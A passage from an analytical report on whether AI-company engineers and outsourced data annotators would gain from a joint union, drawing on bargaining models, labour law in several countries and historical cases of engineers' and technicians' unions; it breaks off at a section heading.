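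Engineers and annotators would not have equal power, which weakens the case for a joint union. Suppose the engineers' μ is 0.6, the annotators' is 0.2 and the surplus is 100. Each group's share is its own μ times one minus the other's μ, divided by one minus the product of the two, so the engineers get about 54.5 and the annotators about 9. If a joint union had the average power, 0.4, it would win 40. The engineers would be worse off even if they took all of it, so only the annotators would want to merge. They would gain from any split that gave them more than 9.

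The model also does not determine how a joint union would divide its gains. The firm cares only about the total wage bill, and a union that values only its members' total pay does not care who receives it. One group could get all the gains and the other only the minimum. In practice the members would have to settle this by voting, and Google's raters could outvote DeepMind's engineers as easily as assembly workers could outvote the toolmakers.

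Upmann and Müller wrote the paper partly to explain events in Germany, where several professional unions had stopped bargaining alongside larger ones. Vereinigung Cockpit became the pilots' recognised representative in pay talks. The doctors' association, Marburger Bund, negotiated its first separate pay agreement in 2006. The train drivers' union, GDL, then fought the railway company Deutsche Bahn for almost twelve months for its own agreement. South Korean law began to allow several unions in one company in July 2011, and the country's labour commission dealt with more than 600 related cases in the next fourteen months.

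These cases show that skilled groups leave joint bargaining when they think they can get more, but they do not show which model is right. Hospitals cannot treat patients without doctors, and trains cannot run without drivers. Horn and Wolinsky's model already predicts that groups like these will bargain separately. The stronger claim would need cases where workers who could easily cover for each other also left a joint union, and the three German professions are not such workers.

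The result is also limited by Upmann and Müller's assumption that the firm produces nothing if either group stops work. Their example is pilots and flight attendants, since a strike by either grounds the aircraft. This assumption rules out the case that makes a joint union worthwhile in Horn and Wolinsky's model, where the firm keeps operating with the group that did not strike. Upmann and Müller concede in a footnote that a firm that can partly replace strikers may still make a profit during a dispute, and annotators who compete with software can be partly replaced. Their weakness would still give the engineers little reason to merge with them, though for the reason given in the automated-labelling row.

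### Which case fits an AI company in 2026

For ordinary rating work, automated labelling looks like the closest fit. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, studied what a fixed budget buys in human and synthetic data when a developer trains a model on comparisons between answers. People chose the better answer in the human data. In the synthetic data, one AI model wrote the conversations with two candidate answers, and a second model picked the better answer by majority over 32 votes. The human comparisons cost about $1.30 each and the synthetic ones between one and two cents.

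The researchers trained three small open models on synthetic data and on human data, and had another AI model judge the results. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. When they spent $13,000 on 10,000 human comparisons, two of the three models beat the best synthetic result on general helpfulness, but none did on summarising. Combining the two kinds of data did not help.

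An AI judge might favour AI-made data, so two of the researchers rated a sample of the same answers. The judge agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other, though they checked only 50 comparisons per task. The $1.30 estimate comes from a 2022 project that used crowdworkers, so it is a poor guide to work by lawyers or doctors who charge $150 an hour. But for the routine comparisons that many raters make, a developer whose raters walked out could buy a tolerable replacement for a few hundred dollars, at least for models of this size.

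However, AI companies would not spend so much on human annotators if, as a whole, they added almost nothing. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a platform that recruits expert raters, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each. Over a year, that is nearly $1.5 billion. A Chinese feature on Mercor, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), explains why the spending continues. A computer can check whether a program runs, so models can learn to code by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write detailed criteria for judging them.

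Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) are among those who think this demand will last. In *No Last Mile*, they treat human judgement as something that AI systems use up. Rubrics, audits and corrections build a stock of capability that loses value as products, standards and users change, so somebody has to keep renewing it. They estimate that 5 to 7% of all labour could eventually go into such work. Their conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that only people can renew the stock. If AI could write its own rubrics well, the stock might lose value just as fast without creating any jobs.

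Even if they are right about demand, that demand would not give every annotator bargaining power. In their own model, expert judgement earns a premium because few people can supply it, while simple labelling pays roughly what unskilled work pays anywhere in the world. And a group's work can be valuable even when each member is easy to replace. The Chinese feature follows a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who lost work to AI and joined a Mercor project with several hundred others. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced its cancellation. A client that can drop several hundred people without warning would probably not be much troubled if they went on strike for a week.

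Engineers have to compete with software too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, mostly by directing Claude and reviewing what it wrote. Anthropic thinks people are still better at judging which problems matter and which results to trust.

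This pushes engineers' bargaining power in both directions. An engineer who supervises eight times as much code disrupts more work by walking out, but the agents might keep working for some time unsupervised. How long depends on how much human checking they need. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the agents' hours outnumbered the employees' six to one, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so unread work would pile up quickly in a strike.

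Junior engineers have lost more than senior ones. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) cites the same Anthropic study as showing that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires, though total technical hiring rose. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers there said in April that they had hired fewer people because of AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told an interviewer the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition" had grown.

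AI agents that can replace both engineers and annotators weaken the groups' bargaining position, but under the half rule they don't give either group a pay-related reason to join the other. Suppose the agents keep the company's income at 50 when the engineers strike and at 45 when both groups strike, while a strike by the annotators alone still costs only 5. The engineers now add 50 and win 25, half of what they won before, and the annotators win 2.5. A joint union adds 55 and wins 27.5, the same as the separate unions' total.

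The result changes if the agents need somebody to check their work and either group could do much of the checking. If the company still earns 95 with only the engineers and 50 with only the annotators, but nothing with neither group, separate unions still win 27.5 in total, while a joint union wins 50. The result therefore depends on whether a company could ask annotators to do the engineers' checking during a strike, or engineers to do the annotators'.

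A GlobalLogic rater who grades chatbot answers and a senior engineer at DeepMind generally would not gain from sharing a union, but some workers between them might. Platforms such as Mercor recruit coders to write programming tasks and judge a model's solutions, and a junior engineer could do much the same work. If junior engineers refused to do it, the company could buy more from the platform. Horn and Wolinsky's model gives these two groups a reason to form one union, even though only the junior engineers have stock and permanent jobs. By the same reasoning, senior engineers have a financial reason to stay apart from both groups.

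No one has measured how much an AI company would lose if its annotators or engineers stopped work, so this sorting is a judgement from indirect evidence. The sorting will probably change within a year or two as the agents get better at checking each other.

### What the models leave out

Both models assume that one employer pays both groups, but most annotators work for vendors. A strike by annotators stops the vendor's work first, and the AI company can send the tasks elsewhere. If staff at one supplier struck, Google might lose only a small fraction of what annotators add to its income, and the vendor can pay its staff only out of what Google pays it. A union would have to cover most of the suppliers to put real pressure on Google. Even then, a joint union with the engineers would be bargaining with more than one employer.

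The models also assume that members care only about their own group's pay and jobs. Some people care about more than that, as the meat cutters did when they struck for their worst-paid members. An engineer who earns several hundred thousand dollars a year may well accept 47.5 instead of 50 to see raters properly paid, particularly if the raters are colleagues in the same group chat. Upmann and Müller acknowledge that they did not model differences in what workers want or the self-interest of union leaders.

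Real unions also have more options than forming one union or two. The UAW gave its toolmakers a separate vote, which kept some of a craft union's power inside an industrial one. This helps explain why joint unions with strong skilled groups survive although bargaining models predict separate unions.

Pay may not be the main reason for AI engineers to organise. In the models, workers without a union earn the lowest wage they would accept. AI engineers already get far more than that by moving between companies, or by threatening to. But an individual engineer usually cannot get a company to change how it uses its product by threatening to leave. Some AI staff have sought such changes, including limits on military use.

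Demands like that do not fit a model about dividing money. If the engineers win a ban on a weapons contract, the annotators get it too, whether or not they belong to the union. Two unions cannot each collect a separate ban, so the engineers lose nothing by letting annotators join the demand. Annotators would also bring information. Under the half rule, the rater in Arkansas who spotted a false claim about ginkgo might add almost nothing to the company's income, because the rule measures only what the company loses if the rater stops work. It leaves out what a patient could lose if nobody reports the answer.

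## Labour law on which workers may bargain together

Even if engineers and annotators agreed to share a union, the law often would not require an employer to bargain with them as one group. American law gives some skilled employees a vote on whether to share a bargaining unit with other employees. It also denies protection to supervisors and independent contractors, and it usually lets a company refuse to bargain with its vendors' staff. British law has no special vote for skilled employees, but vendors' staff face much the same obstacle.

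### The American vote for professional employees

Under the Wagner Act, a federal board, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), decides which workers belong in a bargaining unit. In 1947 Congress amended the Act through the Taft-Hartley Act, which bars the Board from putting professional employees in a unit with other workers unless a majority of the professionals vote for it.

Societies of engineers and chemists had pressed for this rule because unions were organising engineers together with technicians and draughtsmen, and the societies feared that their members would lose professional standing. The Supreme Court enforced the rule strictly in *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). The Board had put nine other employees into a unit of 233 professionals at Westinghouse without asking the professionals first. Although the nine could hardly have outvoted the professionals, the Court held that the Board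 had exceeded its powers.

Professionals get a ballot, known as a Sonotone ballot after a 1950 case, that asks whether they want to share a unit with the other workers and whether they want the union to represent them. Suppose a company employs 100 engineers who count as professionals and 300 raters who do not. If 60 engineers vote against sharing and 70 vote for the union, the engineers get a unit of their own. If 60 vote for sharing, the Board counts all 400 workers' votes on the union together.

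The raters have no equivalent vote on whether to share a unit with the engineers. The law therefore leaves the decision to the engineers, who, according to the bargaining models, usually have a financial reason to refuse. However, the rule restricts only the Board, so a company and a union may agree to a mixed unit without a vote.

Whether software engineers are professionals depends on the job. The work must be mainly intellectual and varied, require constant judgement, and produce output that cannot be standardised by the hour. It must also require advanced knowledge usually acquired through long, specialised study at a university. A research post that requires a doctorate in machine learning probably meets this definition. Many companies hire programmers without a relevant degree, which weakens the case for treating programmers as professionals. A rater with a PhD who grades the same answers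 as other raters would probably not qualify. A lawyer who writes the criteria for judging a model's legal advice might.

The most recent example of a mixed technology unit is at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. The docket for NLRB's *Wikimedia Foundation, Inc* (2026) lists software engineers, research scientists, accountants, lawyers, fundraisers and service-desk staff in one unit. They voted 158 to 14 to join the CWA, five weeks after the union applied, under election terms the foundation had accepted. Lawyers are a clear example of professional employees, yet the docket shows a single tally, with no separate vote for professionals. Perhaps the two sides agreed that nobody in the unit met the definition, or perhaps the docket omits the professionals' answers to the extra question. Either way, engineers and service-desk staff can share a unit when they have the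 same employer and it does not resist.

### Leaving a mixed unit

Engineers in a mixed unit could try to leave it through craft severance, in which the Board lets a skilled group break away from a larger unit and bargain alone. The AFL had long complained that the Board favoured the CIO's plant-wide units. Congress responded in 1947 by forbidding the Board to reject a craft unit merely because it had earlier approved a broader one.

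For some years the Board made severance fairly easy for traditional crafts. In *Mallinckrodt Chemical Works* (1966) it began to weigh all the circumstances, including the group's separate identity, the history of bargaining at the workplace and how closely the group's work was tied to everyone else's. Few groups have broken away since. AI engineers work closely with the people who test and operate their models, so engineers who had voted to join a mixed unit and bargained in it for ten years would probably be refused severance. American law thus makes it much easier for engineers to stay out of a mixed unit at the beginning than to leave it later.

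### Supervisors and independent contractors

Taft-Hartley also removed supervisors from the Act's protection. A supervisor is someone who can use independent judgement, on the employer's behalf, to hire, dismiss, discipline, promote or assign other employees, among other powers. One such power is enough, so some team leaders at AI companies would qualify. Managing AI agents does not make an engineer a supervisor, because the definition refers to "other employees".

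In 1974 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Act also excludes managerial employees, who make or carry out company policy with real discretion. A senior researcher who decides whether a model is ready for release might be a managerial employee. Such researchers are among the best placed to stop a dangerous release, but if they count as managerial, an American company can lawfully dismiss them for joining a union.

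Many expert raters on platforms such as Mercor work as independent contractors, whom Congress excluded from the National Labor Relations Act in 1947. Contractors who jointly refuse to work below a certain rate also risk an antitrust claim, because the law may treat them as rival firms fixing prices. The Board looks at who controls the work and whether the worker really runs a business, so a platform can't settle the matter by calling someone a contractor. In 2023 the Board decided that make-up artists and hairstylists at the Atlanta Opera were employees, and it adopted a test that makes it somewhat easier to find that workers are employees. The Board may not keep that test. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, and Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicted that the Board would start rethinking union-friendly precedents from the Biden years.

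### When Google counts as an employer of its vendors' staff

American employers have to bargain only with their own employees. An essay in IPS Journal describes this limit as ill-suited to dealing with concerns about AI. The main exception is joint employment, in which two firms count as the employer of the same workers. The current rule on joint employment dates from 2020. The National Labor Relations Board adopted a broader one in 2023, but a federal court in Texas struck it down before it took effect, and the Board formally restored the 2020 text in February 2026. The Service Employees International Union is challenging the 2020 rule in a federal appeals court (James and Blakely, 2026, *NLRB Withdraws 2023 Joint Employer Rule, Reinstates 2020 Standard in "Ministerial" Action*).

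Under that rule, printed in full in NLRB's *Withdrawal of 2023 Standard for Determining Joint Employer Status* (2026), a client company is a joint employer only if it has and regularly uses "substantial direct and immediate control" over at least one of wages, benefits, hours, hiring, discharge, discipline, supervision and direction. The union has to prove this.

- Setting vendor workers' actual pay rates counts as control over wages. Paying the vendor its costs plus a fee does not.
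- Instructing the workers how to do the job counts as supervision. Limited, routine instructions about what to do, and when or where, do not.
- Deciding to dismiss a worker counts as control over discharge. Refusing to let that worker continue on the contract does not.

The distinction between removing a worker from a project and discharging them matters for anyone who reports a danger. If a rater warned Google about a model's medical advice, Google could have the vendor take the rater off the project, and the rater might lose the job as a result. Google would still not have exercised control over discharge in the Board's sense.

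Detailed rating instructions are probably a union's best evidence that an AI company controls raters' work, because telling raters exactly how to score an answer would come close to supervising them. The company could reply that it had only described the product it was buying, since the rule does not treat setting "objectives, basic ground rules, or expectations" for a contractor as even indirect control.

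### The YouTube Music case

The AWU won under this rule, which employers generally prefer, but gained nothing from Google. In 2019 Google hired Cognizant, a services company, to maintain the quality of YouTube Music's data with a team in Austin, Texas. The AWU applied in October 2022 to represent part of that team and named both firms as employers. An NLRB official ruled in March 2023 that the firms were joint employers, and the workers then voted 41–0 for the union, according to NLRB (2025). The Board upheld the ruling that July because Google directly controlled the workers' supervision, benefits and hours.

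Google and Cognizant refused to bargain. An American employer cannot appeal directly against a union's certification. To challenge it, the employer has to refuse to bargain, wait for the Board to issue an order finding the refusal illegal, and then appeal against that order. The Board issued its order in January 2024. The contract between Google and Cognizant, which they had extended every year until then, ran out in February.

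In April 2025 the appeals court in Washington dismissed the appeals and cancelled the National Labor Relations Board's order without deciding whether Google had been a joint employer. Henderson (2025), in *Alphabet Workers Union-Communication Workers of America v. National Labor Relations Board*, wrote for the court that the firms no longer had a relationship on which to base a duty to bargain. The court called the timing "troubling", because the official's ruling had come around the usual date for renewing the contract, but held that letting a contract expire on its own terms was not manipulation. All the parties, including Google, had argued that the case should continue.

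Cognizant now does some of the same work for Google overseas, and its lawyer believed that none of the Austin workers was still with the company. Bloomberg Government's *Google Dodges Joint Employer Bargaining Order Via Court Test* concluded that the case shows the litigation and business tactics open to companies in Google's position. The contract ran for a year at a time, and the legal process took two years from the vote to the court's decision. A client that orders data work by the project could leave long before a court ruled against it.

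The appeal did not cover eight other charges the union had filed, including one over retaliatory dismissals. Henderson noted that the Board could revive its joint-employer finding in those cases.

### The Accenture case

A later dispute has gone further. Writers and visual design analysts at Accenture Flex, a subsidiary of the consulting firm Accenture, work remotely across the United States on content for Google. They voted for the AWU in 2023. In April 2026 the Board, with two Republican members and one Democrat, unanimously ordered Google to bargain as their joint employer, but Google has not yet done so.

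That order, *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC, as joint employers* (Murphy, Prouty and Mayer, 2026), is narrower than it sounds. The two Republicans had not taken part in the original ruling that Google was a joint employer. They found only that Google could not argue the point again before the Board, and they left both sides free to contest it in court. The Board also refused to make Google compensate the workers for what bargaining might have won them, because a 1970 precedent rules this out. Prouty, the Democrat, would have overturned that precedent, under which a company that refuses to bargain for two and a half years risks little more than an order to start bargaining.

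Google told the Board that in July 2024 it had stopped setting wage and benefit standards for Accenture Flex, and argued that this removed a critical reason for treating it as an employer. The Board declined to consider the change, which came after the original hearing. A client that guarantees decent pay for its vendors' workers supplies evidence that it employs them, so American law gives it an incentive to withdraw the guarantee.

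The workers do have a contract with Accenture. NABET-CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable* reports that they were negotiating their second contract when Google refused to join the talks. Within a week of the NLRB's order, Google had decided to appeal, according to Smith's *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling* (2026). Google filed its petition in Washington, D.C., and the union filed in the Ninth Circuit, on the West Coast. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Consolidation Order* (2026) assigned both petitions to the Ninth Circuit by random draw.

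A final victory over Google would not by itself put these writers in the same unit as Google's engineers. Since *Miller & Anderson* (2016), the Board has been able to combine a company's own staff with workers it jointly employs, without either firm's consent, if the two groups have enough interests in common. Engineers who counted as professionals would still have a separate vote. The Board has changed its position on combined units three times since 2000, and its new majority could change it again.

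Taft-Hartley also limits what engineers can do for raters outside the unit. If Google is not a joint employer of the raters, a union may not call Google's engineers out on strike to make Google drop a vendor in dispute with its own staff, because that would be a secondary boycott, meaning pressure on a neutral company. The refrigeration engineers in the 1904 meat strike worked for the same firms as the meat cutters, so the modern ban would not have stopped their union from calling them out.

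### Britain

British unions that cannot persuade an employer to recognise them can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee. The union first writes to the employer and names the group of workers it wants to represent, called the bargaining unit. If the employer agrees to talk, the two sides have 20 working days to negotiate. The committee then checks that the union has enough members and support to proceed. If the two sides cannot agree on the unit, a panel decides it. If most workers in the unit belong to the union, it may win recognition without a ballot. Otherwise, the workers vote.

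According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Annual Report* (2025), the union recognition process took an average of 28 weeks in cases with a ballot. At that pace, the DeepMind staff whose unions applied in November 2026 would have a result in late May 2027. The report also describes reforms that Parliament has since passed. Under them, unions would no longer have to show at the start that most workers were likely to support them, or win votes from at least 40% of the whole bargaining unit in a ballot.

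A panel asks whether the bargaining unit is compatible with effective management. It also considers the views of both sides, existing bargaining arrangements, the workers' characteristics and location, and the need to avoid small, fragmented units. The unit only has to be appropriate, even if a better one exists. In the year to March 2025, panels had to decide the unit in eight cases and accepted the union's proposal in six.

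In September 2026 a panel rejected a proposed bargaining unit that was close to a craft unit. The GMB, a general union, wanted to represent welders, platers, steelworkers and labourers at a ship-repair yard in Aberdeen. These workers made up 40 of the yard's 69 operational staff, and the rest included engineers, painters and crane operators. The union argued that fabrication workers were a distinct group and that people in the industry traditionally joined unions by trade.

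In the Central Arbitration Committee's *Bargaining Unit Decision* (2026), the panel found that the proposed unit had unclear boundaries because it left out the joiners and machinist but included labourers who worked for everyone. A more clearly defined fabrication unit would still have put staff on the same projects, with the same contract and some of the same pay rates, on different terms. The panel put all 69 staff in one unit and left out only two managers.

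Craft unions in Gompers's time did not have to meet a test like this. The test would make it harder for DeepMind's engineers to form a unit without testers or support staff who worked beside them on the same terms. Engineers whose pay and contracts were very different from those colleagues' would have a better case for a separate unit. But the panel cannot add a vendor's raters to the unit, because it considers only the workforce of the employer named in the application.

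Wikimedia's British staff formally work for Safeguard, an employer of record, which is a firm that hires people on another organisation's behalf. Their union, a branch of the CWU, asked for a bargaining unit of all British staff, but Safeguard wanted to leave out managers, lawyers and human resources staff because of possible conflicts of interest. The union argues in *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (Wiki Workers United, 2026) that managers are subject to the same conditions as other staff and should have a say in them. A panel was due to decide by 20 November. Taft-Hartley required the American Wikimedia unit to leave out supervisors, but British law has no such automatic exclusion.

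The two Wikimedia groups also could not have formed one unit. The American unit excludes everyone based abroad, and CWA says the staff organise through each country's legal framework. Even engineers who do the same job for the same foundation end up with separate contracts.

Vendor staff in Britain bargain with the vendor. When the union United Voices of the World sought recognition for people working at the Science Museum, the employer in the Central Arbitration Committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2025) was their contractor, Wilson James. Outsourced porters, security guards and receptionists at the University of London tried to make the university bargain with them, but the High Court rejected their claim in 2019. Even the narrow American rule on joint employers is more generous to vendor staff than anything in British law.

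Statutory recognition also covers little of what worries AI engineers. The Aberdeen panel noted that the procedure relates to pay, hours and holidays. DeepMind could agree to bargain over military contracts or protection for staff who report a danger, but a recognition ballot would not force it to. American employers must bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which include discipline and dismissal, so a recognised American union could insist on negotiating a rule against punishing staff who report a hazard. Neither country generally obliges a company to bargain over which customers it serves.

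Since 30 October 2026, independent unions in Britain have also had a right of access to workplaces, in person and online, to meet and recruit workers. A union needs no minimum level of support, but the employer and its associated companies must have at least 21 workers between them (HSF Kramer, 2026). The union may not use its visits to organise strikes. If the employer refuses access, the Central Arbitration Committee can order it.

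Google UK quickly reached an agreement with Prospect, a union for professional and technical staff. The agreement allows sessions at Google's offices, including King's Cross, Kelly (2026) reported in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. Google described it as covering "Google UK's employees", so it may not help the union reach vendor staff in the same building. A union could ask the vendor for access instead. Chapman (2026) writes in *Employment Rights Act* that the official code of practice deals with workplaces the employer does not control.

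### Germany and Kenya

German employees can elect a works council, which represents staff at a workplace whether or not they belong to a union. The employer needs the council's consent for certain decisions, including those on working hours and on technology that monitors staff, but the council cannot call a strike. Engineers and office staff share one council, which does not represent senior executives. Agency workers can vote in the client company's council elections if their placement is due to last more than three months. Staff of a contractor that sells a complete service elect a council at their own company, as moderators at some vendors have done.

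In Germany, unions usually negotiate pay, often for a whole industry, and most large unions are industrial unions. In 2015, after strikes by train drivers and other professional groups, parliament changed the law so that when rival agreements overlap within one workplace, the agreement of the union with the most members there generally prevails. A larger union's agreement could therefore displace that of a small engineers' union. But an industry-wide agreement can cover both a client and its vendor only if both firms fall within its scope.

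Kenya's constitution gives every worker the right to join a union, and an employer there must recognise a union that represents a simple majority of the employees entitled to join. Staff at a vendor such as Sama could use this law to bargain with Sama. Their claim on the foreign client is less certain. In 2023 a Kenyan judge provisionally found that Meta was the primary employer of moderators who worked for Sama, with Sama acting as its agent. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that Meta could face the moderators' claims in Kenya. A final judgment that Meta was the primary employer would give vendor staff a stronger claim on the client than American workers have.

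The table assumes that the AI company agrees to no more than the law requires. In the Kenyan row, the annotator is in Kenya and the engineer is abroad.

| Where the law applies | Could a lab engineer and an on-site contractor's employee share a contract? | Could a lab engineer and a vendor's annotator in another country share one? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Only if the AI company is a joint employer, the Board approves a combined unit and any professionals vote to join it | No, the Act does not cover the annotator |
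| Britain | No, the contractor's staff bargain with the contractor | No |
| Germany | Partly for agency workers, through the client's works council; for other vendor staff, only if one industry agreement binds both firms | No |
| Kenya | Only if a court treats the AI company as the contractor's employees' real employer | No, Kenyan law does not cover the engineer |

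## Case histories: unions of engineers, technicians and game testers

American engineers argued in the 1930s over whether to share a union with technicians, well before Congress gave professionals a vote on the question. The technicians included laboratory staff and draftsmen, who turned engineers' designs into working drawings. They worked beside engineers for less pay, which makes them a closer match for today's raters than assembly workers are. However, most technicians had the same employer as the engineers, while raters usually work for a different employer than AI engineers do.

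### One union for all technical workers

In August 1933 two professional societies, one of architects and one of civil engineers, published minimum pay rates for draftsmen that started at 40 cents an hour. About 200 angry draftsmen met that evening, and within two weeks they and other technical workers had founded the Federation of Architects, Engineers, Chemists and Technicians (FAECT). Heifetz, in a history written for a network of progressive planners, puts its membership at more than 6,500 by the end of 1934, mostly laboratory technicians, draftsmen and chemists.

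FAECT admitted people who did technical work for a wage, with or without a degree, and it turned employers away. *Our best organizer!*, a study of the union's bulletin by ABI Collective, a group of building-industry workers, reports that one employer wrote to congratulate the union on this "correct decision". The union's openness had limits, since its bulletin treated women mainly as members' wives, who formed auxiliaries that picketed and handed out leaflets.

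FAECT first tried to join the AFL, which already had a union for engineers, architects and draftsmen. According to an archive guide from NYU Libraries, the AFL union reported 3,600 members in 1936 and FAECT 6,000. The AFL union's convention voted that year to let FAECT in, but its president blocked the merger. FAECT joined the CIO in January 1937. On federal work-relief projects, it won longer paid hours and an end to pay tiers, which helped its lower-paid members most.

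FAECT's leaders wanted engineers and technicians in one union, but many engineers did not. *Collective Bargaining for Engineers* (Fisher, 1946) describes an election in August 1944 at two plants of an electrical manufacturer. Of the 131 eligible engineers, 97 voted, about two-thirds of them for FAECT. Fisher talked to 15 of them. Many had voted for FAECT to avoid the United Office and Professional Workers, a CIO union of office staff that was recruiting at the company. They later regretted the choice, because draftsmen and technical staff outnumbered them in FAECT too. In 1946 FAECT merged into the office workers' union.

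Most engineers at another electrical company stayed out of FAECT from the start. Nearly half of the technical staff there had signed FAECT cards by early 1944, but only a fifth of the 320 design and development engineers had. The labour board let the professionals choose, and 61% voted for a separate bargaining unit. They gave Fisher's investigation several reasons, including higher salaries, professional pride and the fear that technicians would outvote them. They then formed their own association, which the company recognised. The engineers' bargaining unit excluded technicians, though FAECT still welcomed them.

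Fisher concluded that engineers organised mostly to avoid being absorbed by another union. But in union elections, often about a third of the engineers voted for an AFL or CIO union. In a Canadian survey that Fisher cites, 92% of the engineers and scientists who replied wanted to bargain collectively in their own unit, and 35% would have accepted a mixed unit if it were the only option.

### The Radiation Laboratory

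FAECT's most sensitive campaign was at the University of California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, where physicists were developing ways to separate uranium for the atomic bomb. Members at a nearby Shell research laboratory suggested the campaign, and a group of mostly professional staff formed a local in late 1942 or early 1943. Rossi Lomanitz, a young physicist and one of the organisers, described what followed in an oral history, *Interview of G. Rossi Lomanitz* (Mullet, 2001).

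At the end of July 1943, a day or two after the laboratory's director offered him a more important job, Lomanitz learned that the army was about to draft him. Officials gave him three different explanations for the decision. His local draft board thought it was wrong and tried to defer him. Two other employers offered him work that would have justified a deferment, but each withdrew the offer by the next day. He entered the army on 20 September, and the local dissolved soon afterwards.

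Heifetz quotes an August 1943 memorandum in which General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, told the Secretary of War that the local had "already seriously compromised the security of the Berkeley work". In November, President Roosevelt heard that Philip Murray, the CIO's president, would tell the union to stop organising there.

Several of FAECT's officials were communists, and the army feared espionage. Lomanitz denied that anyone had ever asked him for secrets. The army would probably have objected just as strongly to a craft union of physicists with the same leaders, so the episode is poor evidence about whom a union should admit. It does show a weakness of belonging to a national federation, since the government could stop the campaign by pressuring one man. Lomanitz also recalled worrying about what would happen if only one government had such a weapon, but he did not describe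 trying to raise this through the union.

### The Engineers and Scientists of America

Many engineers formed independent unions during and after the war, and in 1952 some of these unions founded a national federation, the Engineers and Scientists of America (ESA). ESA estimated that unions represented 55,000 of the country's 500,000 engineers in 1957, and that 20,000 of them belonged to ESA. *Engineers and Unions* (Garner 1974), an article in the radical magazine *Science for the People*, describes two camps inside ESA, one that wanted a national trade union and another that wanted a professional society that would hold the right to bargain but seldom use it.

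Some of ESA's member unions were mixed, with technicians or production workers alongside the engineers. The mixed unions were more willing to picket, strike and charge higher dues. Many engineers elsewhere feared that if technicians joined, employers would stop seeing engineers as professionals. The mixed unions tried and failed to take ESA into the newly merged AFL-CIO. Large locals at Minneapolis-Honeywell, Sperry Gyroscope and Western Electric then left, and ESA dissolved in 1960.

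The dispute over technicians helped break up ESA, but it is hard to say how much. The locals left because of disagreement over the AFL-CIO, and people who wanted to admit technicians also tended to favour the AFL-CIO and a more militant union. Garner plainly sympathised with the mixed unions and may have made the division look tidier than it was.

After leaving, the Honeywell local looked to the United Auto Workers for support and the Sperry local to the electrical workers' union, but the engineers at all three companies soon voted to end union representation. The labour market probably mattered more here than the unions' membership rules. Engineers' median income rose by 48% between 1953 and 1960, far more than men in any other occupation gained, so an engineer who bargained alone seemed to do well. By 1967 unions represented only 45,000 of more than 800,000 engineers. In Sweden the share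 was above 70% in the late 1950s, so engineers do not always reject unions. Meiksins and Smith (1993), in *Why American Engineers Aren't Unionized*, point out that Canadian and western European unions did better than American ones at recruiting beyond industrial workers and public employees.

Garner also notes that most plants of the time could keep producing for a while without their engineers, so engineers could force a quick settlement only if production workers respected their picket lines. The production unions usually asked the engineers to join them in return, and most engineers refused. At a company called Arma, the engineers promised to join the electrical workers' union, got its support on the picket line and won their strike. An AI company could similarly keep selling its existing models for some time if only its engineers walked out.

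### Boeing's engineers and technicians

SPEEA, now the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace, began among Boeing's engineers in Seattle in 1944 and has more than 24,000 members. It admits both engineers and technicians but bargains for them separately. At Boeing's main sites, one unit covers engineers and other professionals and another covers technical workers, each with its own contract and vote. Boeing's assembly workers belong to a different union, the Machinists.

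The engineers bargained alone for about 25 years before the technicians joined. HistoryLink's *SPEEA Union (Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace)* dates the addition of a new group, almost certainly the technical workers, to early 1972, after appeals. Engineers also joined first at Boeing's plant in Wichita, Kansas, in 1995, followed by the technical workers in 2000, according to the timeline in SPEEA's *Current Negotiations*.

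The engineers and technicians have acted together despite being in separate bargaining units. In 2000 about 17,000 of them struck for 40 days, the largest white-collar strike in American history at the time, and won improvements to their contracts.

In February 2013 the engineers and technicians voted separately on similar offers that replaced the traditional pension with a savings plan for new employees. About 54% of the engineers who voted accepted. About 53% of the technicians refused, and they also authorised a strike, which they would have had to carry on without the engineers. A month later the technicians accepted a contract that still closed the pension to new employees. A single unit would not have served them better then, because the offer would have passed narrowly if the union had counted the two votes together. Voting separately let the technicians refuse the first offer, but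 they had little power to keep the pension open to new employees.

### Microsoft's long-term temporary staff

In the 1990s Microsoft used thousands of workers hired through staffing agencies. Some worked alongside permanent employees for years and became known as "permatemps". A federal appeals court ruled that long-serving permatemps could count as Microsoft employees for its discounted share scheme, and in 2000 the company agreed to pay $97 million to settle the case.

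The Washington Alliance of Technology Workers (WashTech) began in 1998 as part of the CWA. Permanent and temporary staff could both join. In 1999, nearly all of a team of about 18 temps working on Microsoft's tax software asked for a union contract. Several agencies employed them, and none would bargain with the group. Microsoft said it was not their employer and soon discontinued the software.

WashTech was open to these workers, but employers kept them from getting a contract. The union turned to training, advice and lobbying, including campaigns over overtime pay and moving jobs abroad. In 2004 it had 365 dues-paying members and about 16,000 followers who paid no dues.

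The lawsuit helped the temps more financially than the union could, but it also made their jobs less secure. Microsoft began to limit temporary assignments to a year, followed by a break of at least 100 days, so that temps would not look like permanent employees. In 2014, a union was formed by 38 people who tested apps for Microsoft through the vendor Lionbridge, and two years later Lionbridge laid them all off.

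### Game testers and the studios that followed

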